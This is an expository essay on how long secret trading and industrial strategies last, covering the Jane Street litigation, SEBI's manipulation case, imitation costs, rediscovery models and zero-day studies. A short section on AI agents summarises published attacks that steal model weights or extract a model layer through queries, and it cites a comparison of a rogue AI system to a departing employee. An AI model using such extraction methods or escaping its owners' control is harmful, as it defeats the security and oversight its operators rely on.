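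In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2014) measured skill in dollars by multiplying a fund's excess return before fees by its size. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years. About half of the average came from giving investors a wider spread of investments, and the rest came from choosing shares and timing purchases.

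One example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, the fund beat its benchmark by 2 percent a month on about $40 million. In his last five, it beat the benchmark by only 0.2 percent a month, but on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. The monthly gain rose from less than $1 million to more than $20 million, though someone looking only at the percentages might think Lynch had become less skilled.

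Other researchers have questioned parts of this account. *Scale and Skill in Active Management* found strong evidence that funds do worse as the industry grows, but no statistically significant effect of a fund's own size in estimates that avoided known biases. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandled departures from the best fund size. But Gagliardini, Scaillet and Barras (2022), in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that great investment ideas are difficult to scale up and that most funds still add value in dollars. The warning against judging skill by percentage returns holds even if the exact model is wrong, as it may well be.

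A manager who wants to keep percentage returns high can refuse money or give it back. The hedge fund firm Citadel planned to return about $7 billion to clients in 2023, and Fortune (2023) explained that managers sometimes do this to stop their funds from growing too large to invest profitably. *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026) shows that the firm still planned to return money three years later, and puts the total for 2017 to 2025 at roughly $33 billion. The Medallion fund also limits its size, so it earns its famous percentage returns on a limited amount of money.

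### Growing from a small start

A small trader can earn a high rate of return because small orders hardly move prices, but that rate falls as the trader's capital grows. For example, an AI system might start with $10,000 and a secret strategy that doubles its money every year until its profits reach a ceiling of $10 million a year. After ten years, the system would have about $10 million. From then on it would gain $10 million a year, so after twenty years it would have about $110 million. Without the ceiling, it would have more than $10 billion.

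Xu and Shulman's departing employee catches up with a trillion-dollar fund in about 13 years, but only if the strategy keeps working at close to that scale. If it can absorb only much smaller sums, the employee might never catch up.

The ceiling also applies to rich rivals. The hundred-market strategy needs positions of about $111 million, so a fund with a trillion dollars could earn no more from it than a small trader who has reached $111 million. The fund could still spend its extra money on looking for other strategies. Running several strategies at once raises the ceiling, provided that they do not all trade the same assets in the same direction.

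A low ceiling can even help an edge survive, because nobody can bet enough to correct the price. The political betting exchange PredictIt limits each trader to $850. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that its prices in 2024 were less accurate than those of exchanges without such a cap. Over the final month before the presidential election, PredictIt's prices implied an average 53 percent chance that Donald Trump would win, while those on the uncapped exchanges implied 57 to 60 percent. Anyone could see this gap, but a trader who was sure that the right figure was 58 percent could spend only $850 on contracts at 53 cents each and expect to make only about $80 before fees.

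### Secret methods of making a product

The profit from a secret way to make something has a different limit, set by demand and production. Suppose a company can make a part for $6 that costs its rivals $10. It can charge slightly less than $10, take most of the customers and earn nearly $4 on each part. If customers want a million parts a year at that price, the secret is worth at most about $4 million a year. To sell more, the company has to lower its price, usually for existing customers as well as new ones, much as a trader who places a larger order pays a higher price for all of it.

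Small advantages can be worth far more in manufacturing than in trading. Trading on the 10-basis-point signal earns about $93,000 a year in a market where $250 billion changes hands. A manufacturer with annual sales of $1 billion that secretly cuts its costs by 10 basis points of sales earns an extra $1 million a year. It keeps the whole saving because it already has customers and does not need to increase its sales. A newcomer with the same secret but no customers would gain very little, since a 0.1 percent price cut is unlikely to win many buyers.

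Production also takes longer to expand than a trading position. The company with the $6 part may need factories, machines and workers before it can supply a million customers. Its early profits may not pay for them, but outside investors could. Berk and Green compare the skilled managers in their model to firms with valuable projects, which can raise money on competitive terms because good projects are scarcer than capital. Investors can judge those managers by their past returns, but a new manufacturer has no such record and may have to show investors how its method works.

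## How secret strategies leak, and why copying can still fail

A secret strategy can leak through people, documents or observed behaviour. A company risks a leak when it shows its method to investors. Employees pose a similar risk, because a trader who helped build a strategy will still remember how it works after joining a rival.

### Jane Street v. Millennium

In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund company Millennium and two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, who had resigned from Jane Street that February to join Millennium. Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) gives the firm's account. Its staff began studying a particular market in 2018, and in 2023 they placed deliberately expensive trades to learn how that market behaved. The results were so counterintuitive that colleagues doubted them at first, but profits grew several times over in the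 second half of the year. Jane Street said it knew of no competitor with a similar strategy.

The team grew from five people to about 25, and each new member could leak the strategy. As an invented example, if each member independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would rise from about 10 percent to 40 percent. Everyone signed a confidentiality agreement, but Jane Street did not usually forbid departing employees to join a competitor. The profits could also expose the strategy. While still at the firm, Schadewald suggested leaving them out of its internal profit records because such large numbers might attract attention.

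Jane Street inferred the leak partly from its profits from the strategy, which fell by half in March 2024. It blamed a competitor using the same strategy. Both traders denied using its secrets. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Schadewald called it impossible that they had cost the firm more than $150 million in February and March, because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He suggested that Jane Street had lost money by taking extreme risks.

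A fall of half is close to the 53 percent drop that Kyle's single-auction model predicts when a first rival arrives. But in that model the rival gains about 89 cents for every dollar the holder loses, and $4 million is less than 3 cents for every dollar of $150 million. Continuous trading might explain the gap, because it can lead two traders with the same secret to destroy most of their joint profit, but so might an ordinary bad month. The damage does not seem to have lasted. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reports that, according to the defendants' lawyers, Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two traders left.

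Part of the secret leaked through the lawsuit itself. Jane Street had blacked out much of its complaint, and its lawyer feared that even naming the country would help others work out the strategy. At a hearing on April 19, the defendants' lawyers accidentally revealed that the strategy involved options (rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price) in India. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that the hearing also revealed the strategy's 2023 profit of $1 billion. Rivals now knew where to look and roughly how much they might make. Schadewald argued that Jane Street was treating the size and inefficiency of India's options market as its own secrets. If those facts were a large part of Jane Street's advantage, the disclosure in court may have done more damage than the two traders could.

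The judge refused to bar the traders from using the strategy, because money could later compensate Jane Street for any harm. He ordered the firm to specify its secrets, though BNN Bloomberg reports that only the court and outside lawyers could see the description for the time being. Going to court to protect a secret therefore means sharing it with more people. The two sides settled before trial, in December 2024, on undisclosed terms. Claims Journal (2024) notes that the case had raised the question of whether a trading strategy could be protected as a trade secret, which the settlement left unanswered.

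### Where the Indian profits came from

India's market regulator, SEBI, read press reports about the lawsuit and began examining Jane Street's trading that April. On July 3, 2025, it accused the firm of manipulation in an interim order, which is attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024, when options on an index of Indian bank shares expired. In its account, Jane Street spent the morning buying about half a billion dollars' worth of the banks' shares and futures (contracts to trade the shares later at an agreed price), which supported the index. Meanwhile, it used options to bet the equivalent of nearly $4 billion that the index would fall. It then sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down. Jane Street lost money on the shares and futures but made far more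 on the options, and its profit for the day was nearly $90 million. Trading in the options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares, so a firm could move the index by trading shares and profit from a much larger position in options.

Jane Street denies this. It told SEBI that the trades managed its exposure to price movements, according to Global Trading. *More than arb*, an article on Risk.net, describes an opportunity that existed that morning without any manipulation. Option prices implied an index level 110 basis points higher than share prices did, so a trader could profit by buying the shares and using options to bet against the index. The two positions would normally be about the same size, but SEBI put the options position at 7.3 times the share position. The article's source says that Jane Street was running parallel strategies, which might explain the mismatch.

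Some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. SEBI added up the price changes at each of Jane Street's purchases of ICICI Bank shares and got a total rise of 1,653 rupees, against a fall of 1,659 rupees from everyone else's trades. The total rise exceeds the share price of about 990 rupees because it counts the same small rise again after every dip. It shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not what the price would have been without those purchases.

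According to Fortune (2025), SEBI said it would seize $570 million in "unlawful gains". That equals about 13 percent of Jane Street's Indian trading profits from January 2023 to March 2025, but SEBI had analysed only 21 days in detail. SEBI lifted a trading ban once Jane Street deposited the money. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares had risen when the firm sold. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that the firm has also argued that earlier investigations by SEBI and the exchange found no evidence of manipulation.

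The tribunal has not even decided what evidence Jane Street may see. The firm wants detailed order records, including who was on the other side of its trades, and SEBI called the request "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the request and SEBI said the matter was still at the investigative stage.

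If SEBI is right, some of the profits came from moving prices rather than predicting them. Copying that would take a lot of money and a tolerance for legal risk, but no secret knowledge. Outsiders cannot tell whether the disputed trades belonged to the strategy in the lawsuit, because so much of Jane Street's description is blacked out. The $1 billion is therefore poor evidence of how much a discovery about a market can earn.

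Jane Street's Indian revenue was $2.3 billion in 2024 but only about $500 million in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Revenue Shrank Before SEBI Trading Ban* (2025). By then SEBI had acted to curb heavy options trading on expiry days, the exchange had sent Jane Street a warning letter, and every rival had heard about the market. Any of these could have caused the fall.

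### How quickly industrial secrets spread

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through suppliers, customers, employees who changed jobs, and informal contacts between engineers.

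Processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products. A rival can buy a product and take it apart but may never see inside the factory. A trading strategy is like a process because its owner doesn't have to sell it. Mansfield's figures are averages, and an owner who takes unusual care, as Renaissance does with its strict secrecy rules, may keep a secret for much longer.

Firms often choose secrecy even though they know secrets leak. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories run by American manufacturers. On average, the laboratories considered secrecy effective for 51 percent of their product innovations and patents effective for 35 percent. For process innovations, the figures were 51 and 23 percent. An earlier survey, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues,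 1987), also found secrecy more effective than patents for processes, but less effective for products.

A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the method. This is a bad bargain if the owner cannot tell who is copying the method, and copying is hard to detect inside a rival's factory or trading computer. A secret that lasts only a year can still be valuable if its holder uses the time well. The laboratories in the 2000 survey rated being first to market about as highly as secrecy for protecting new products.

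### What others can learn by watching

Someone who keeps a strategy secret still reveals something about it by using it, as the informed trader in Kyle's model does with every order. Jane Street claimed that its competitors could not work out its strategy from the market because they saw too little. It also claimed to have noticed a newcomer's orders "mirroring" its own soon after Schadewald moved. Both claims could be true, because recognising a familiar pattern in anonymous orders is much easier than discovering an unfamiliar one.

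Regulators can see more than rivals can. SEBI used exchange records that identified Jane Street's accounts to reconstruct the firm's trading minute by minute. It had noticed that a few traders kept taking by far the largest positions on days when options expired. A strategy that goes unnoticed at a small scale may attract attention once its holder makes full use of it.

The law requires some disclosure. In the United States, for example, large investment managers must file quarterly lists of their share holdings on Form 13F. These lists become public after a delay, and they omit bets on falling prices and managers' reasons for buying. They show a good deal about investors who keep the same shares for years, but almost nothing about those who hold shares for only minutes.

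In *Copycat Funds*, Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004) tested how much mutual funds' published lists of holdings were worth to a copier. They constructed imaginary funds that bought whatever certain expensive American mutual funds had last reported owning. The real funds earned more before expenses, but the copies did about as well after expenses because a copier does not have to pay for research. For slow strategies like these, investors could get most of what they would have paid for by copying public filings.

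### Why a holder may hold back

If using a secret reveals it, the holder has to decide how quickly to use it up. *The Durable Information Monopolist* (Anderson and Smith, 2008), an early draft, illustrates this with a story about Winston Churchill from a play and a 1974 book. Churchill supposedly knew from decoded messages that German bombers would attack Coventry, but did nothing because defending the city would have shown Germany that Britain could read its code.

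Their model turns this all-or-nothing choice into a gradual one. A trader knows whether an asset is worth 0 or 1, and nobody else does. At each moment the trader buys or sells at a rate N, and observers see

dY = N dt + σ dW,

where dY is the order flow they observe over a short time dt, dW is random trading by others, and σ is the strength of that noise. As in Kyle's model, the price is the observers' best estimate of the asset's value, given the orders they have seen.

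An impatient trader would prefer to trade heavily right away, but that gives the secret away and leaves less to earn later. The best plan is to trade fastest when the price is furthest from the true value and to slow down as the gap closes. If observers can see the orders more clearly, the trader places smaller ones. It then takes just as long to earn any given share of the total profit from the secret, but that total is smaller.

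In Kyle's model the trader knows when the secret will become public, but in Anderson and Smith's the market may close at any moment, at a constant rate r. This rate could also represent the chance per unit of time that a leak or an independent discovery ends the advantage. Anderson and Smith find that if r quadruples, the trader uses the information twice as fast and the secret is worth half as much. A holder who expects to keep a secret for a long time therefore has reason to use it discreetly.

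The model covers knowledge of a single fact, but a trading method can produce a new fact every day. Observers who learn today's fact from the price may still not know tomorrow's. They would have to infer the rule behind many trades, so a method may survive far more use than any single fact.

### Why a leak may not transfer the edge

Even a rival who knows a secret may find it expensive to copy. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that, on average, copying one cost about 65 percent as much as creating it and took about 70 percent as long.

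Copying can also fail altogether. Lippman and Rumelt (1982), in *Uncertain Imitability*, modelled an industry that any firm may enter, but where no firm knows beforehand how efficient it will be. Nobody fully understands why the best firms do well, so each entrant pays to try and gets a partly random result. Suppose an attempt costs $10 million, and one in ten produces a business worth $80 million while the rest produce nothing. The average attempt is worth $8 million, less than it costs, so nobody else tries. The successful firm keeps earning high profits even though anyone may compete with it.

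The same confusion makes it harder to copy a firm's advantage by hiring its employees. A rival that does not know what makes the firm successful does not know whom to hire, and an employee may be wrong about which part of the work mattered. Jane Street's two former traders do not illustrate this well, since both had worked closely on the strategy and one had managed its implementation.

*Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) examines a different obstacle to copying. It models a strategy as a set of N choices, where the value of each choice depends on K of the others. For example, a trader who reacts within a second may profit from a short-lived signal only if trading costs are also very low. A rival who copies the speed but not the low costs may do worse than before.

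If K is zero, meaning that no choice affects the value of another, the rival can improve one choice at a time and eventually reach the best strategy. When many choices interact, this method usually gets stuck at a mediocre strategy that no single change can improve. Trying every combination is impractical, because 50 yes-or-no choices allow about a quadrillion of them. Rivkin also proved that finding the best combination is one of a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

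A rival who can see most of the original strategy starts from a better position, but small errors still do a lot of damage. If the rival gets each choice right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all N right is p^N. For 50 choices and a probability of 0.95, that is about 8 percent.

| Chance of copying each choice correctly | All 10 choices right | All 50 choices right |
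|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A firm that copies 50 choices with 95 percent accuracy makes 2.5 mistakes on average. If the choices are independent and equally valuable, the copy keeps about 95 percent of the benefit, but if they depend on one another, two or three mistakes may ruin the copy.

Trying again helps only if the copier can tell when an attempt has succeeded. If each attempt has an 8 percent chance of producing a perfect copy, and the copier does not keep making the same mistakes, success takes about 13 attempts on average. Judging an attempt by its trading results is slow, because gains and losses from luck are much larger than the expected profit on any single trade, as they were for the 10-basis-point signal in the previous section.

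Complexity therefore protects some edges much better than others. Cash WinFall depended on one simple insight, and several groups on the same campus were using it within a term. An imperfect copy may also hurt the original holder. A rival who buys the right shares slightly too late may make little money but still push up the price the holder pays for the rest of an order.

### What changes for AI agents

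An AI agent will not resign to join a competitor for better pay, and a strategy that needed 25 people at Jane Street might need only one agent. But the agent could be stolen. A thief who copies all of a program's files gets every choice right without understanding any of them, so the 8 percent in the table becomes nearly 100 percent. Uncertainty about what makes a strategy work would then offer little protection.

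However, a thief would have to take the right files. Xu and Shulman's comparison of a rogue AI system to a departing employee holds only if the valuable knowledge leaves with the system. A model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but an agent that discovers a strategy while working may record it only in separate notes or code. Someone who steals only the weights gets a system that might find the strategy again, while the notes alone may contain the strategy in plain language. The weights alone are hard to secure. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 distinct ways to attack them.

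An agent that runs on another company's computers also leaves records there. In 2025 a court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered OpenAI to keep user conversations it would normally have deleted. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the order also covered many businesses that used its models through their own software, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. The businesses covered had no part in the dispute. A trader's reasoning may exist only in memory, but an agent's logs can contain every idea it considered, and employees of the host company may be able to read them. Running the agent on its owner's computers avoids this risk, but the owner then has to guard against theft.

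Outsiders can also learn about a model from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary queries to recover one complete layer of each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack needed answers to many chosen questions and did not recover the rest of either model. If a trading agent answers nobody's questions, rivals can study only its orders.

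## How to estimate the time until someone else finds it

A secret that never leaks can still lose its value if someone else discovers it independently. Nobody can predict when that will happen, but a simple model gives the odds.

### The simplest model

Suppose n rivals are searching, each finds the secret at a constant rate of λ per year, and one rival's success or failure doesn't affect another's chances. The rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone finds the secret if nobody has yet, is then nλ. The expected wait is 1/(nλ) years, and the chance that nobody has found the secret after t years is exp(−nλt).

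If 20 rivals each have a 1 percent a year rate of finding the secret, the combined rate is 20 percent a year and the expected wait is five years. Rivals find half of such secrets within three and a half years, and about 14 percent stay secret for at least ten years. Any particular rival would take a century on average, so a holder who considers rivals one by one may feel much safer than they should.

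If the strategy earns $10 million a year until someone finds it, it will earn $50 million on average. With twice as many rivals, it would earn half that.

In this model, a secret has a 14 percent chance of lasting another ten years whether the holder found it yesterday or twenty years ago. That would be true only if all secrets were equally hard to find.

### When some secrets are harder to find

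Suppose instead that λ varies from one secret to another according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. It has a shape k and a scale θ, and the average λ is kθ. The smaller k is, the more the secrets differ. Averaging exp(−nλt) over all the secrets gives the share that survive to time t:

(1 + θnt)^(−k).

The table keeps the 20 rivals and the average rate of 1 percent, with k = 2 and θ = 0.005.

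| Years | Still secret if all are equally hard | Still secret if difficulty varies | Rediscovery rate among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 83% | 18% a year |
| 5 | 37% | 44% | 13% a year |
| 10 | 14% | 25% | 10% a year |
| 20 | 2% | 11% | 7% a year |
| 30 | 0.2% | 6% | 5% a year |

The rediscovery rate in the last column falls because rivals find the easy secrets early and leave the hard ones, although no individual secret becomes harder to find. The expected wait for a new secret is ten years, twice as long as before, because a few very hard secrets last a very long time. The expected remaining wait rises to twenty years once a secret has lasted ten, and to forty once it has lasted thirty.

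A secret's age is evidence that it will last only if other people have been searching for it. If a pattern has stayed secret for thirty years because nobody else studied that market, those years don't show that it is hard to find.

### When rivals search alike

Suppose the 20 rivals form four groups of five, and the members of each group use the same data and methods, so they all find the same things at the same time. There are then in effect only four searchers, so the rediscovery rate falls from 20 to 4 percent a year and the expected wait rises from five years to 25. But when a group does find the secret, five rivals start using it at once. In Kyle's single-auction model, this reduces the holder's profit by 88 percent, while a single rival would reduce it by 53 percent.

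Rivals who resemble the holder are much more likely to find the secret, because the holder's methods have already worked once. If five of the 20 rivals use those methods and each finds the secret at a rate of 20 percent a year, while the other 15 stay at 1 percent, the expected wait is about ten months. Rivals running the same AI model as the holder may be just as likely to find it as those five.

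### When rivals know there is something to find

People search harder when they have reason to expect a profit. Suppose each of the 20 rivals has a discovery rate of 1 percent a year for three years, and then a newspaper reports the holder's profits and each rival's rate rises to 10 percent. The secret has a 55 percent chance of surviving the first three years. If it does, the expected time until a rival finds it is another six months, and its chance of lasting another year is 14 percent.

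The court hearing that exposed Jane Street's profits in India could have caused such a jump in the rediscovery rate. The holder of a strategy cannot treat that rate as fixed, because taking larger profits may raise it.

### Software flaws that researchers kept secret

Some of the best records of guarded secrets come from computer security. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed. An exploit is a program that uses one or more flaws to break into a system. Like a trading strategy, an exploit is most valuable while few people know about it.

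*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, analysed 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, before AI models could do this kind of work. Some of the group's members had worked for governments.

The study's best-known results are that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year, that about 40 percent of the exploits became public over the 14 years, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. No constant rate can produce all three. At 5.7 percent a year, outsiders would find and disclose about 56 percent of the flaws in 14 years (1 − 0.943^14), and an exploit would last about 17 years on average.

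The real figure was 40 percent rather than 56 because Ablon and Bogart could not follow most of the exploits for 14 years. The group found 18 of them in 2013, for example, and the study ended in March 2016. On average, outsiders had less than seven years to find an exploit. If we apply 5.7 percent a year to each year's finds, only for as long as the study followed them, we get a prediction of about 31 percent. That is below the actual 40 percent, and below the 36 percent that remains after removing eight exploits that the group disclosed itself. So 5.7 percent was too low for this collection, and the shortfall from 56 percent is not evidence that outsiders found the easy flaws early and then slowed down.

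Ablon and Bogart's estimate is low partly because of how they calculated it. They took the share of the stockpile that had become public in each calendar year, then used the median of those shares, which gives no extra weight to a year when an unusually large share became public. With 30-day periods the median was zero, because in most of those periods nobody found any of the flaws. The stockpile also included flaws that fewer people had reason to look for, such as flaws in products their makers no longer maintained.

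Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 exploits from the day the group found each flaw. Outsiders found 26 of these, about 21 percent, in the first year. Over the next seven years, they found roughly 11 percent of the remaining exploits each year. These figures are probably too high, because the 127 exclude exploits that went out of use without outsiders ever finding them.

We would expect a high first-year rate followed by a lower one if some flaws are harder to find than others. Ablon and Bogart nevertheless judged the rate roughly constant, given the small sample, and estimated it at 0.145 a year, which gives an average life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years. The table compares their data with that constant rate and with a gamma curve, (1 + 0.6t)^(−1/2), chosen to match the data at one and five years.

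| Years | Still secret in the data | Constant rate | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 87% | 79% |
| 3 | 63% | 65% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 8 | 33% | 31% | 42% |
| 30 | no data | 1% | 23% |

The gamma curve fits the first year better. The constant-rate curve is closer at eight years, though few exploits were left to observe by then. The data don't clearly show which curve is right, yet their thirty-year predictions differ enormously. The average lifetime of 6.9 years depends on the constant-rate curve. The median lifetime of about five years is more secure because it comes directly from the data.

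Even this data misses some rediscoveries. Ablon pointed out in CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* that the study could count only those that became public, so a foreign government might have found the same flaw and kept quiet. But Clary (2017) noted in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that public discoveries may also overstate how often rival intelligence agencies find one another's secrets, because the agencies have different needs and may search in different places. Traders who discover a signal have little reason to publish it, so counting public disclosures in finance would probably miss most rediscoveries.

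### Why another study found more rediscovery

Herr and Schneier (2017) studied flaws that people had reported to software makers. In July, they announced in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that 15 to 20 percent of the flaws had each been discovered independently by at least two parties within a year, around three times RAND's headline figure.

The team later found mistakes in its count. Google's automated testing system had generated some of the duplicate reports for the Chrome browser, and some people had reported the same flaw twice. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides from that summer, gave an overall rediscovery rate of 10.1 percent. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), the revised study from October, put it at 12.7 percent of 2,679 serious flaws. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for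 the Firefox browser and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was 3.5 percent, but that was only two flaws out of 57.

The team counted a rediscovery if a second party reported a flaw after the first report but before the public learned of it, so these are not really yearly rates. Once a flaw is public, people have little reason to report it again. For some open-source programs, the period between the first report and disclosure may be as short as a week. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The team would presumably have counted more if the period had been longer.

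The records also miss some cases where more than one party found the same flaw. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the researcher.

The two studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of secret. RAND's group wanted flaws it could use to break into systems, while Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw reported, which probably brought in more flaws that were easy to find. Many of the people who reported flaws also searched the same popular programs, sometimes with the same tools and for the same rewards. Some of their discoveries may not have been independent, because researchers who publish several flaws in one program show others where to look.

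The rest of the disagreement comes from how the rates were calculated. RAND's 5.7 percent is a median share of a whole stockpile. The first-year figure for its 127 exploits is 21 percent, close to the Android rate.

Herr and colleagues' data can also be used to test whether all flaws are equally easy to find. If they were, about 6 percent of the rediscovered Chrome flaws would have been found a third time, but the actual share was about 20 percent. For Firefox and Android, the actual share was about 30 percent, compared with expected shares of 7 and 12 percent respectively. Some flaws therefore seem to be much easier to find than others or to attract much more attention. The test isn't perfect, because some flaws took longer to fix and some people report the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards.

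### Simultaneous discovery in science

Scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 examples in 1922 (cited in Clancy, *How common is independent discovery?*), and the sociologist Merton collected 264 in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), Merton proposed that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. Scholars had reached similar conclusions many times, and Merton (1963) complained that they never took the idea any further.

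If Merton was right, almost any secret would eventually have a second finder. But we can't calculate a rediscovery rate from a list of shared discoveries, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Publication also ends the count of rediscoveries, much as a software fix does, because other scientists then learn the result and nobody can tell when they would have found it themselves.

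In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for shared discoveries by automatically searching more than 40 million articles for papers that had independently replaced the same earlier work in later citations. Merton's model assumed that the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution, which is what chance produces when every discovery has the same expected number of finders. Li and colleagues found a long tail: a few discoveries had far more finders than the model predicts. The extra repeat finds in Chrome show the same pattern, and differences in difficulty or attention could explain both.

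Automatic counts need checking, though. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a different method and flagged 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers examined 80 highly cited ones, and only 34 were independent discoveries. In another 30, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers.

Races between scientists are easier to see in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the database to identify teams competing to publish first. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that they studied more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. The losing teams were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21 percent fewer citations.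 Scientists who finish second thus still get much of the reward, so they have a reason to continue even when they suspect a rival is ahead.

In a survey by Hagstrom (1974), nearly two thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once in their careers. Most discoveries may still have no second finder close behind, because a 3 or 4 percent chance of being scooped on each project is enough to produce that figure among scientists who have completed 30 projects.

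The protein data also support the idea that obvious value attracts searchers. In *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the proteins that looked most promising in advance attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and less carefully. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Someone who makes an obviously valuable discovery therefore probably has rivals close behind, even when the work is hard.

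### What makes early rediscovery likely

The time it takes to find a secret is a poor guide to how long it will last. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that finding a usable flaw takes roughly a month, yet half of the exploits in the study lasted about five years. One possible reason is that software contains so many flaws. If a program has 1,000 equally findable flaws and a rival finds ten a year, the rival has about a 1 percent chance of finding a particular one in a given year. Similarly, one of thousands of similar trading signals may stay private for years, but a market's only large opportunity may be found sooner because everyone who studies that market is looking for it.

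A secret is also at risk if common tools can find it. Once set up, a fuzzer (a program that feeds unexpected data into software until the software crashes) can find shallow flaws in seconds. Reading the code by hand can take months but finds deeper flaws. The trading equivalent of a shallow flaw might be a pattern that a standard statistical test finds in public share prices.

Ablon and Bogart's collection shows how strongly searchers' habits affect what they find. One analyst exploited what turned out to be the same flaw in two versions of a system, in 2005 and again in 2008. Another developed three exploits and didn't learn that they all used the same flaw until someone else made it public.

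A discovery in new territory is also more likely to be found by someone else soon. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that they usually find flaws fastest in new, small or little-known software, where nobody has yet removed the easy ones. A former manager of exploit developers thought the best sign that an exploit would last was that other experts had already searched thoroughly for that type of flaw. Something that many capable people have already missed is probably hard to find, which is also why age matters in the gamma model. Traders who use a newly released dataset lack this evidence, because their rivals may all have started searching it in the same week.

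Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, and open and closed source code, and found no statistically significant differences in how long exploits lasted. But they had only 63 rediscoveries to analyse, so they could easily have missed real differences. Figures that the security company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues suggest that a flaw's severity affects how often people rediscover it. People rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 percent in the next two severity categories. The most damaging flaws may be harder to find.

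News of one discovery can lead people to find similar ones. After researchers learned that the computer worm Stuxnet had used flaws in the handling of fonts, so many of them searched for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole type. Ablon and Bogart counted 24 exploits whose flaws lay very close to one that had become public, and 13 of these had also become public by the end of the study. A trader may therefore lose a secret because a rival published a different one about the same market.

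A strategy that depends on several discoveries is safer, especially in its first years. Suppose a rival needs five years on average to find a strategy. If the strategy requires a single insight, the rival has an 18 percent chance of finding it in the first year. If it requires three insights, one after another, and each takes 20 months on average, the expected wait is still five years, but the first-year chance is only about 2 percent. The danger then grows, because a rival who has been searching for four years may already have two of the three insights. The Cash WinFall strategy was exposed from the start because it required only one insight.

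## How often AI systems find the same things

AI agents now search software for flaws on a large scale, and many of them find the same ones. In 2026 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in servers and Android phones, were receiving duplicate reports every day. The kernel's *Security bugs* guidance now tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI's help to treat it as public, even if they have good reason to think nobody else knows about it. In the security team's experience, several researchers find such flaws at the same time, "often on the same day".

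The rule removes even a short period of secrecy. Kernel developers can hold back the fix for a secret flaw for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, while companies prepare to install it, but they release fixes for publicly known flaws immediately. Anyone who finds a flaw with AI should still keep the program that demonstrates it private, because the program could do harm.

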